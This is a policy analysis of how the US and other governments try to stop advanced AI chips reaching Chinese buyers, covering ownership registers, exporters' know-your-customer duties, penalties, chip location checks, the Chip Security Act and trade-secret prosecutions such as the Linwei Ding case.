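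In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its beneficial owners. In *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues at the law firm Mayer Brown put the number of companies still covered at about 20,000, or one in 1,600 of the original total. These are foreign companies registered to do business in a US state, and they don't have to report owners who are US persons.

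FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and announced that it would delete the information US persons had already reported. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Secretary Scott Bessent said the change would spare millions of law-abiding business owners a burden "without compromising our national security". According to Bisanz and colleagues, FinCEN plans a single deletion that will also remove domestic companies' records from the database. The statute is still in force, and the law firm Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* suggests that the exemption may not settle the matter. A future Treasury could restore the duty, but companies would have to file again.

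The exemption depends on where a company was formed, whoever owns it. Someone in Shenzhen can own all of a Delaware company without reporting it to FinCEN, while a Malaysian company that registers in California must report its foreign owners. The exempt companies pose the greater risk of chip diversion, because a buyer that looks American needs no export licence to buy from American sellers.

But the register would have added little in the prosecutions so far. Truthful filings by Janford, Hao Global and Earthmade would apparently have named the people prosecutors later charged. Losing the register matters more where a Chinese group secretly owns an American company, because the group would previously have had to disclose its ownership or commit a crime. American banks must still ask many corporate customers who owns them when they open an account, although FinCEN has to revise that rule as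 well.

### Europe closes its registers and partly reopens them

The EU went furthest towards public access. A 2018 directive required member states to let anyone see who owned a company. The EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022 in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*.

Luxembourg's register was open to anyone with an internet connection. Users could consult it for any reason, and could copy and share the data. One of the claimants, WM, argued that publishing his interests would expose him and his family to kidnapping, blackmail and fraud. The court accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious intrusion into private life, but held that opening the register to everybody went beyond what was strictly necessary. France, Germany and the Netherlands were among the countries that then cut back public access, according to Free Malaysia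 Today's *SSM defends limited access to beneficial ownership data* (2025).

The privacy argument against public registers is a good one. Most beneficial owners have done nothing wrong, and a list that links wealthy people to their assets is useful to criminals. Harm from publication is hard to undo. If the purpose is to help police and banks, they can be given access without making the register public.

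But journalists, as well as police and banks, find front companies. Journalists exposed Skycom partly through Hong Kong's public company register. The court said that journalists and campaigners who work on money laundering have a legitimate interest in ownership information, as do people who want to know who is behind a company they may do business with.

A 2024 directive turned that reasoning into rules, which member states had until 10 July 2026 to put into national law. Journalists, civil society groups and academics who work on financial crime get access without having to prove an interest in each company. People likely to enter into a transaction with a company can also apply if they want to avoid a link to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. A chip seller might qualify if its customer were in Rotterdam and it could connect its worry about diversion to one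 of those offences, but it would have no such route for a customer in Singapore.

### What registers have achieved

Britain's register is the easiest to judge because anyone has been able to search it for free since 2016. *The Companies We Keep* (2018), an analysis of the data by the campaign group Global Witness, found about 4,000 beneficial owners listed as under the age of two. It also found that more than 10,000 companies had named a foreign company as their owner, often in breach of the rules. Some of the ages were probably typing errors, but the registrar had accepted the entries. At that time it had little power to question what companies filed.

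Since November 2025, new directors and beneficial owners of British companies have had to prove their identity, and existing ones had a one-year transition period. It is too early to measure the effect. Identity checks should remove invented people from the register, along with real people who don't know that a company has named them. In Singapore, an agent's staff allegedly made one person a director, shareholder or owner of more than 200 companies without that person's knowledge. The checks won't stop someone who agrees to be a nominee and shows their own passport. Criminals can also take over a verified identity, and FATF reports that people in Singapore have misused others' national digital logins to form companies.

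There is little evidence on how disclosing owners affects crime, and most of it concerns property. From 2016 the US Treasury required title insurers in certain counties to report the people behind companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage. Matthew Collin, Florian Hollenbach and David Szakonyi found no clear effect on such purchases. Hidden owners who feared exposure would probably have bought less or bought elsewhere, so perhaps they didn't believe that anyone would check the names.

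The same researchers got a different result in Britain, which in 2022 began to require foreign companies that own land to register their beneficial owners. Purchases by companies from tax havens fell. The British rule had a stronger penalty, because a company that hasn't registered can't become the legal owner of land it buys or easily sell land it already owns. But Parliament passed the law within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when sanctions were also deterring some buyers, so the register may not explain the whole fall.

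Scottish limited partnerships, a legal form that money launderers had favoured, are another encouraging case. After Britain made them disclose their controllers in 2017, registrations fell to about a fifth of their earlier peak, according to Global Witness. Some users may have moved to a different kind of company. If so, the rule was a modest success against money laundering but possibly no help against smugglers, to whom the kind of company matters little.

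No published study appears to have measured how registers affect export-control evasion. The property research suggests that disclosure changes behaviour when the owner stands to lose something valuable over a false or missing entry, but not when nobody checks the form.

### Can an exporter in California look?

In Singapore, an exporter can't look up a customer's owners in the central register. ACRA's *Filing with the Central Register of Registrable Controllers (RORC)* explains that members of the public can't view or buy the information, and that even a company's own shareholders can't unless they are officers of the company. The customer can't send the exporter a copy of its register of nominee directors either, because ACRA's guidance forbids companies to show it to any member of the public. An honest owner can still tell the exporter who he is, but the exporter can't compare his answer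 with the official record.

In Malaysia, an exporter can see who a customer's registered beneficial owners are if the customer agrees. SSM's *Beneficial Ownership Information* lists anyone the beneficial owner has authorised in writing among those with access. The application needs the consent of all the registered owners and costs RM20, about $5. Someone has to submit it in person at a counter in Kuala Lumpur, and the registrar emails the result within three working days of payment.

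For an order worth millions of dollars, a seller should always ask the buyer for signed consent to check its entry in the register. The check won't expose a customer who has told the registrar and the seller the same lie, but it can reveal that a buyer has given them different names. A refusal to sign is also a warning sign. Banks don't need this consent, because they have duties under money-laundering law. Chip sellers have no such duties and therefore no such access, although they are expected under the EAR to know their customers.

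American officials can ask their counterparts in Singapore for help. Singapore's financial intelligence unit can search the registers and share what it finds with foreign agencies. Pillai said Singapore takes as little as three days to handle a straightforward formal request for legal assistance, and about ten weeks on average for a complex one. Ten weeks is soon enough for a prosecution, but the servers could reach China well before then.

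### A filing duty for chip buyers

Governments could instead require buyers to register their beneficial owners when they purchase the chips. The EU will introduce a similar rule for other expensive goods in July 2027. A foreign company that buys a car for private use in the EU for €250,000 or more, or a yacht or aircraft for at least €7.5 million, will have to enter its beneficial owners in a register. A server with eight advanced chips can cost more than €250,000.

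The United States could make such a filing a condition of sale. A buyer of more than a handful of servers would give BIS the names of its owners and controllers, the source of the money, and the address where the machines will run. BIS would issue a number, and no seller could ship without it. The condition would also have to apply to every resale, or a smuggler would have an honest-looking company buy the servers first and then resell them.

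Where a sale already needs a licence, as sales to most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore have since November 2026, BIS can ask for all this in the application. The filing would add most where no licence is required, and for sales inside the United States, where FinCEN no longer collects owners' names. It would also bring together information now scattered among sellers. If one man bought from four server makers through four companies, as Bruchhausen might have done, each maker would see only its own customer, but BIS would find his name on all four filings. Lying on the form would be a crime even if the chips never left the country, because the form goes to the US government.

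Open Ownership (2021), which advises governments on these registers, told FATF that registers triggered by particular activities face "substantial issues", above all in verifying who owns a foreign company. BIS would have the same trouble with a buyer from a country whose own register is closed or unchecked, but it would have far fewer companies to check than FinCEN. FinCEN expected 32 million companies to file, which is far too many to investigate, while the buyers of large numbers of AI servers probably number in the thousands at most. Officials could ask each buyer for bank records showing who paid for the company's shares and who is paying for the chips.

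A nominee with a convincing story and a clean bank account might still pass the checks. Earthmade's owner would also pass if he gave his own name and a false address for the servers, and nobody visited the address.

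## What a seller must know about its customer

No government collects such filings yet, so identifying a chip buyer is mainly the seller's job. Several of the chip rules apply only to a seller that has knowledge, so how much the seller must find out depends on what US law counts as knowledge.

### What counts as knowledge

Under the EAR, a seller has knowledge of a fact if it is certain or practically certain of it, or if it has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". BIS quoted this definition in a 2004 proposal to change it. Officials can infer such awareness from evidence that the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or deliberately avoided learning the facts.

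BIS wanted to replace the phrase "high probability" and add a "reasonable person" standard, which could have made a careless seller responsible for what a sensible one would have noticed. But the old wording remains in the EAR, where it has been since 1996, and American anti-bribery law uses the same idea, according to Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog. A seller therefore doesn't "know" that its servers are going to China merely because it carelessly failed to consider where they were going.

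Under the BIS "Know Your Customer" guidance attached to the EAR, a seller can normally rely on what its customer says but has to ask about any red flags. BIS's examples include a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers, a customer who declines routine installation, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag, but a seller that ships without such an explanation risks a finding that it had knowledge. A seller that still has doubts should drop the sale, or give BIS all the facts, for example in a licence application, and wait.

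A company can't escape this duty by deliberately avoiding information, which BIS calls self-blinding. For example, a company might tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods will go. BIS would usually treat such a policy as grounds for a heavier penalty. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so a salesman does not protect his employer by keeping a suspicion from the compliance department.

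The November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security now requires exporters of AI chips to check who owns their customers even when there is no red flag.

### Liability with and without fault

BIS can impose a civil fine on a seller for an honest mistake. Sales to companies on the Entity List and most chip shipments to Malaysia need a licence whatever the seller believes. The headquarters test and section 744.24, however, apply only to a seller with knowledge. The maximum civil fine is about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger.

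A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. If a sales manager ships chips without a licence despite thinking it highly probable that the buyer belongs to a Shenzhen group, her company has violated the headquarters test. She can be convicted only if prosecutors also prove that she knew the sale was illegal.

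### The May 2025 guidance on chip diversion

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on 13 May, lists eleven red flags for chip sales and seven checks to make on new customers. A month earlier, Singapore had warned companies not to use the city-state to evade other countries' chip controls, according to WorldECR's *US issues guidance on advanced chip diversion amid crackdown on third-country shipments* (2025).

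A seller should be suspicious of a customer that bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or bought far more of them afterward. It should also ask questions if the customer has almost no online presence, gives a home address for a commercial quantity of chips, or has an address similar to a listed party's. Another red flag is a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the servers.

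Ownership matters most for two of the flags. One applies when the seller can't determine, or the customer won't say, whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another D:5 country. The other applies to a cloud company that can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

BIS asks sellers to check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. The customer should sign a certificate that names the end user and gives the installation address and the location of its headquarters. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers. BIS also recommends a visit or an independent audit.

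Some of these checks reveal more than others. Nearly every young AI company, honest or not, will trigger the first red flag, because few were buying advanced chips before October 2022. That flag is a reason to ask more questions but weak evidence of smuggling.

BIS also singles out data centres of more than 10 megawatts for extra scrutiny. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts could power about 1,000 of them, not counting cooling. But section 744.24 now requires a licence when a data centre provides a Chinese customer with more than about 95 such servers, which need only about one megawatt. A seller that focuses on large sites could miss many smaller ones to which the newer rule applies.

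A more serious gap in the guidance is that none of the eleven red flags concerns who is paying, and the suggested certificate has no question about it. In the Hao Global, Earthmade and ALX cases, payments from China or from companies with no obvious reason to buy servers were among the best clues. The only red flag about payment on BIS's older list is a customer who offers cash for an expensive item that buyers would normally finance.

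### An order from a three-month-old company

Suppose a three-month-old cloud company asks an American server maker for 100 servers, each with eight H100 chips. At Earthmade's alleged price of about $280,000 per server, the order is worth $28 million. Shipping the servers to the company's country doesn't by itself require a licence, so the seller's duties depend on what it learns.

| Question | Answer | What the seller has to do |
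|---|---|---|
| What has the company bought before? | Nothing; it is three months old | Ask more questions; its age doesn't bar the sale |
| Who is its ultimate parent? | A company with its headquarters in Shenzhen | Apply for a licence, which BIS will probably refuse |
| | It won't say | Drop the sale, or put the facts to BIS and wait |
| | It has none; a local citizen owns every share | Check her documents, then ask who will use the servers |
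| Where will the servers run? | At a freight forwarder's warehouse | Get the real installation address before shipping |
| | In a data centre with 300 kilowatts to spare | Get an explanation, since the servers need about 1,000 |
| Who will use them? | A Beijing AI developer will rent them all | Apply for a licence under section 744.24 |
| | Local businesses, whose contracts it provides | Verify the contracts; proceed if no other doubt remains |

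The Beijing developer's rental needs a licence because 100 servers is just over the limit of about 95. Section 744.24 would not apply to a rental of 90 servers. If a customer cuts its order from 100 servers to 90 after hearing about the limit, the seller has a new reason to ask whether it plans to buy the rest elsewhere.

If all the answers are good and the data centre confirms them, the seller may ship. If the owner turns out to be a nominee for someone in Shenzhen, the seller has not violated the headquarters test, because it asked the right questions and did not know about the arrangement. But if $20 million arrives from an unfamiliar Hong Kong trading company, the seller has to stop and ask why, even after approving the customer.

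### What the penalties have been

BIS fined the American hard-drive maker Seagate $300 million in April 2023. Seagate had sold Huawei more than seven million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, after the United States extended its controls on goods made for Huawei abroad. BIS said the fine was more than twice its estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales.

In July 2025 Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge and pay more than $140 million in total. It had sold about $45 million of products to a Chinese military university that was on the Entity List and was using another name. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer really was.

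Seagate knew it was selling to Huawei and maintained that the rule did not cover its drives, and some of Cadence's staff knew about the false name. The two cases are therefore little guide to how BIS would treat a seller that ignored obvious warning signs and was then deceived by a front company. In December 2024, the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee recommended that BIS charge such sellers with "knowing" violations, according to Grunewald and Fist.

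BIS may be moving that way. *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that depended on what the exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and calls this an escalation. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More "High Probability"-Based Enforcement* interprets the May 2025 guidance similarly.

A simple calculation shows how large a fine has to be to make asking worthwhile. Shipping without asking is profitable on average if

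chance of a fine × size of the fine < profit on the sale.

For the hypothetical order, the maximum civil fine is twice the value of the sale, or $56 million. Seagate's fine was about 27 percent of the sales it was fined for, and the same rate here would mean a fine of $7.6 million. The table shows how likely a fine would have to be for the seller to break even, at two assumed profit margins.

| Profit on the sale | With the maximum fine | With a fine at Seagate's ratio |
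|---|---|---|
| $2.8 million (10%) | 5% | 37% |
| $14 million (50%) | 25% | Never; the profit exceeds the fine |

Epoch AI's central assumption is that outsiders detect about 25 percent of chip diversion, and a detected case doesn't always lead to a fine for the seller. If fines were set at Seagate's ratio, even the seller with the smaller margin would therefore profit on average from not asking about its customer. Even a one-in-twenty chance of having to pay the maximum fine would deter that seller.

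This calculation exaggerates the temptation in some ways. When chips are scarce, a seller that refuses a doubtful buyer can sell to someone else, so it loses little. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, as it did with ZTE, and executives may fear prison more than a fine on their company. But the comparison suggests that BIS would deter careless sellers more with regular fines than with one enormous penalty every few years.

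### End-use checks and the people who make them

Before granting a licence, BIS can check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for the goods. After delivery, it can visit to check whether the goods are where they should be. For servers, an officer can compare serial numbers with the export papers and ask for records of who uses the machines. A visit to a working data centre provides good evidence of what is there that day, but weaker evidence about its customers, who connect remotely, or about servers in another warehouse. Nvidia's inspections of Megaspeed faced the same difficulty.

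Officers generally need the host government's cooperation to carry out these checks. Since October 2022, BIS has been prepared to tighten restrictions on companies whose governments prevent the checks, according to *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*, a law firm's summary. In its November 2026 rule, BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS has not published the evidence against each of the five countries it named.

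The six officers whom Grunewald and Fist counted in mid-2025 covered all of East, South and Southeast Asia from posts in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, India and Singapore. They had to travel to inspect servers in Malaysia or Thailand, which several of the alleged smuggling routes pass through. If each officer made one visit a week, the six would make about 300 a year, and those visits would have to cover every kind of controlled good. BIS can send other staff from the United States, but they also have to cover the rest of the world.

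BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025. For 2026, the White House asked for $313 million and Congress approved about $235 million. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spends on enforcement in a year. They expect fines to cover the extra funding, which is plausible if BIS imposes them.

### What a chip's location can prove

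An inspector has to travel, but a chip could report its own location. In the method that researchers discuss most, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

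If a computer in Singapore gets a reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's key and uses it on another machine. If a chip stays offline, officials can't tell whether it has been moved, so they would need to treat a long silence as a reason for a visit.

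The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip firms, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia already offers customers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which monitors chips across data centres and could indicate which country they are in.

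Location checks would help most against smuggling. If a server sold to a Malaysian company turned up in Shanghai, its serial number would lead investigators to the first buyer, whoever owned that company. A seller that had seen the location report would also find it much harder to plead ignorance. It would have to treat the buyer's next order as suspect, and it could break the law by servicing the diverted server.

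Location checks would do almost nothing about Chinese companies that use chips abroad. A server can report its correct location in Johor every day while a hidden Chinese subsidiary owns it or a Beijing developer rents it. Officials need the cloud company's contracts, payments and customer records to find out who owns or rents the server. Location data could still save them work, because they would no longer have to visit a site just to confirm that the chips were there.

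### The Chip Security Act and rewards for informants

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they have been diverted. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). All three are in the House text, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that a senior Republican released that text on 8 December and that the House could vote within days. The requirement was not yet law.

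The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. It also lets the department choose the method, which could be location signals or merely "periodic" inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a company warned of an inspection can move incriminating equipment first. Random visits would be harder to evade, and nothing in the bill's definition appears to prevent the department from requiring them.

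Informants could help identify who is really using the chips, which location data can't show. A data-centre technician may know which customer uses the servers, and an accountant may know who paid for them. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to reward people who report export violations, but it is not among the three chip bills in the defence package. FinCEN already pays for tips about money laundering and sanctions violations. Its programme may cover some chip cases, but not an ordinary breach of the EAR.

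Grunewald and Fist recommend copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for tips about securities fraud, which they credit with helping to collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. The Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a tip leading to a fine as large as Seagate's would earn between $30 million and $90 million, enough to tempt insiders at even a very profitable smuggling business.

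More tips would mean more work for BIS, which has few people to follow them up. Grunewald and Fist therefore also propose letting private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. This would bring in lawyers whom BIS doesn't have to pay, though courts and companies would have to deal with some weak claims.

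## Trade-secret law as a weapon against diversion

Private suits over export violations would need a new law, but American companies can already sue people who take their trade secrets. Prosecutors can also charge the thieves, and the government can sanction foreign companies that profit from the theft. Although AI chips embody many trade secrets, trade-secret law does little against ordinary smuggling, because a smuggler wants to use or sell the chip and doesn't need to learn how it works.

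### What counts as taking a secret

*Title 18* of the U.S. Code defines a trade secret as business, technical or scientific information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. The information must also be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Chip layouts, manufacturing recipes, source code and customer lists can all qualify.

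Misappropriation includes acquiring a secret with reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means, and using or disclosing such a secret without consent. Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. They do not include independent discovery or reverse engineering, which is studying a product to work out how it was made.

Trade-secret law requires only "reason to know", which is a lower standard than knowledge in the EAR. A company that carelessly buys stolen designs can therefore be liable for misappropriation.

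### The American instruments

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes. Economic espionage means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or an organisation or agent connected to one. The maximum sentence for an individual is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency. Commercial theft carries up to ten years in prison and doesn't have to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors must show that the defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit from the secret, and intended or knew that this would harm the owner. Both crimes also cover anyone who buys or possesses a secret knowing it was stolen.

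The espionage offence covers benefits to any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government. This test is much broader than a 50 percent ownership rule, since sponsorship is enough.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets trade-secret owners sue in federal court. An owner can recover its losses and any further gain the defendant made, and a court can add up to twice that amount if the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously. An owner that lost $10 million could receive up to $30 million. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have officers seize property without warning the defendant, to stop a secret from spreading.

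Both laws apply to conduct abroad if the offender is American or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired three Motorola engineers who brought Motorola's secrets with them. It sold the resulting radios worldwide and demonstrated them at American trade shows. A federal appeals court ruled in July 2024 that those demonstrations were enough for Motorola to claim Hytera's profits from worldwide sales, as Faegre Drinker's *Seventh Circuit Confirms Extraterritorial Reach of the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2024) explains. Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit’s Motorola Decision* (2024) objects that the court too easily borrowed the rule on foreign conduct from the criminal statute, and that the result conflicts with the Supreme Court's caution about applying American law abroad. Other appeals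 courts could disagree.

The International Trade Commission, a federal agency, can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets. In *TianRui v. ITC* (2011), an appeals court upheld a ban on Chinese railway wheels even though the misappropriation had taken place in China. But an import ban can't stop diverted chips, which are leaving the United States or are already abroad. The Commission could keep out a Chinese server built from stolen Nvidia designs, but the ban would have little effect on the maker if all its customers were in China.

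The newest instrument is the U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), known as PAIPA. It requires the President to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets that seriously threatens national security or the economy. He must impose at least five of twelve measures on each company he identifies, unless he grants a waiver. These include freezing its property and adding it to the Entity List, but the Act doesn't allow import bans. "Knowingly" covers those who should have known, which is close to the standard BIS proposed for the EAR in 2004 but never adopted. The Act expires in January 2030.

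The government first used PAIPA in February 2026, three years after it became law. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the case, in which a manager at an American defence contractor sold eight components of hacking tools to a Russian broker called Operation Zero. The State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and his company in the United Arab Emirates, which he had probably set up in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

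OFAC blocked Zelenyuk personally at the same time, under separate powers against cyberattacks. Its 50 percent rule therefore applies to any new company in which he owns at least half the shares. BIS had no such basis for restricting Microblox, because it had not listed that company's owner.

### Does diverting a chip take a secret?

There appears to be no established proposal to use trade-secret law against the diversion of finished chips. The two subjects sometimes arise in the same case. In November 2026, for example, a jury convicted Huawei of both sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets, but those were separate charges about different conduct.

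An argument for using trade-secret law would have to begin with the secrets in the chip. The chip does contain some, but the most valuable are in Nvidia's design files and TSMC's manufacturing instructions. A buyer gets only the working chip and the software needed to run it.

The argument would then depend on a smuggler taking those secrets, and it mostly fails on this point. Someone who ships an H100 from Malaysia to Shanghai has moved an object that its maker sold. The company that trains a model on it learns how fast the chip is, but very little about how TSMC made it. A Chinese company that rents the chip remotely learns even less.

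Some buyers take chips apart, but that is generally lawful. *C. Reverse Engineering* (2017), a chapter in an American Bar Association handbook, describes reverse engineering as "uniformly accepted", even for products built with trade secrets. This freedom also helps enforcement, as TechInsights' work on the Huawei processor showed.

A reasonable reply is that misrepresentation is an improper means, and smugglers often lie to get their chips. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most state laws, says that reverse engineering is lawful only if the person got the product fairly and honestly. A company that obtained servers with a false end-user certificate and then copied the chips might therefore lose this defence. But this argument wouldn't cover the ordinary customer for smuggled chips, who runs them in a data centre and doesn't copy them.

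Software licences often forbid reverse engineering too. A customer who ignores such a term may have broken the contract, but it is less clear whether the customer has also misappropriated a secret. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal judge in California held that breaking such a licence was not by itself an improper means of acquiring a trade secret.

Even with a plausible claim, a chip maker might not want to sue. Smugglers' suppliers usually pay for the chips, so Nvidia would struggle to show a loss, as Bruchhausen's manufacturers did. It would also be suing over sales it had profited from. And a judge can't order a server seized merely because it is in the wrong country. The trade secret's owner must show that the defendant has the secret, probably took it improperly and would otherwise hide it.

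Trade-secret law would be more useful if smugglers were getting inside information. Suppose a chip maker's employee gives a smuggler the company's confidential list of approved customers and its notes on screening new ones. The smuggler could use them to invent a more convincing buyer. The employee would have broken a duty of secrecy, and the chip maker could sue both of them if the information qualified as a trade secret. The chip maker would still have to ask BIS to deal with any servers the smuggler had already bought.

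### Sinovel and Fujian Jinhua

The main criminal cases concern information taken from inside a company. American Superconductor, a Massachusetts company, sold electrical equipment and control software to Sinovel, a Chinese wind-turbine maker. In March 2011, Sinovel stopped accepting deliveries. It had recruited Dejan Karabasevic, an American Superconductor engineer in Austria, who copied the source code from a server in Wisconsin. Sinovel could then run its turbines without buying the software.

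An Austrian court jailed Karabasevic that year. American prosecutors charged Sinovel in June 2013, and a jury convicted it of commercial theft and other offences in January 2018. In July 2018 the judge imposed a $1.5 million fine, the legal maximum, and Sinovel agreed to pay its victim $57.5 million. The court put the victim's losses at more than $550 million, about ten times what Sinovel agreed to pay.

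Sinovel's crime was getting the source code through an insider. It had bought the equipment lawfully and could lawfully have studied it. A Chinese company that bribed an Nvidia engineer for the source code of a chip's software would be in much the same legal position, whether it had bought its chips legally or from a smuggler.

The Fujian Jinhua case shows how differently the Entity List and the courts work. Jinhua was a new state-backed company that planned to make memory chips in China. It hired UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to develop the technology. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, sued both companies in December 2017, alleging that former Micron employees had taken its designs to UMC for use in the project.

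BIS announced on 29 October 2018 that it was adding Jinhua to the Entity List. It said Jinhua's chips would probably use American technology and could threaten American suppliers of parts for military systems. Three days later, prosecutors unsealed an indictment charging Jinhua and UMC with economic espionage. American equipment makers withdrew their staff, and Jinhua's production plans stalled within months.

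UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Micron settled with UMC in 2021 and with Jinhua in 2023. In February 2024, after a trial without a jury, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua of criminal charges because prosecutors had not proved them.

By then Jinhua had been on the list for more than five years. BIS needs only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens American interests, so the verdict doesn't prove that BIS was wrong. That lower standard let BIS act before Jinhua's factory was in full production, but it also let BIS cripple a company that a court later cleared. An acquittal does not automatically take a company off the list.

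### Linwei Ding and his investors

Linwei Ding, then a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential material about the chips and software in its AI data centres. He founded a company in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, while still at Google. Prosecutors charged him in 2024. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

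Less than seven months after the espionage convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on those counts in August because prosecutors had not shown that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The judge left the theft convictions in place because a commercial motive is enough for those. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out that the ruling removed the larger part of Ding's possible punishment.

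Ding had faced up to ten years for each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

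The ruling suggests that hidden customers would also be a problem in espionage cases. If a private company secretly acts for a Chinese ministry, an engineer who gives it designs may believe he is dealing with an ordinary business. Prosecutors would then have to prove what he knew about the customer, which is also often the hardest part of proving a violation of the headquarters test.

The government then used PAIPA against Ding's financiers. On 19 October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan and four investment entities. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) gives the State Department's reasons. MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm, had provided seed money in return for a stake in Zhisuan. Two of the other investment entities were funds that MiraclePlus managed, and one of those funds wholly owned the fourth.

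The Affiliates Rule could not have done this, because it doesn't extend from a listed company to its investors. PAIPA can reach investors who supported a theft, and then the companies those investors own or control. It can also reach the chief executives and directors of companies that took part in or supported the theft.

That reach is useful against people who finance front companies, but the clause on financial support does not expressly require that the supporter knew about the theft. MiraclePlus had reason to ask, because Ding had advertised his experience with Google's internal systems when he applied for funding. A bank that made a routine loan to a company like Zhisuan might have had no such warning. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and promised "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*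 (2026).

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the same five measures for each of the two funds and the company that one of them owns. The measures freeze property and restrict loans, investment, banking and currency transactions. They don't include placement on the Entity List. Americans generally can't sell chips to these entities while their property is frozen, but an Entity List entry would have more clearly limited foreign distributors selling American goods.

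### Taiwan's law for chip secrets

Taiwan protects some of the same technology under its National Security Act. A 2022 amendment created special offences for stealing secrets about "national core key technologies", which include advanced chip manufacturing. The maximum sentence is 12 years if the theft is for China or another foreign power.

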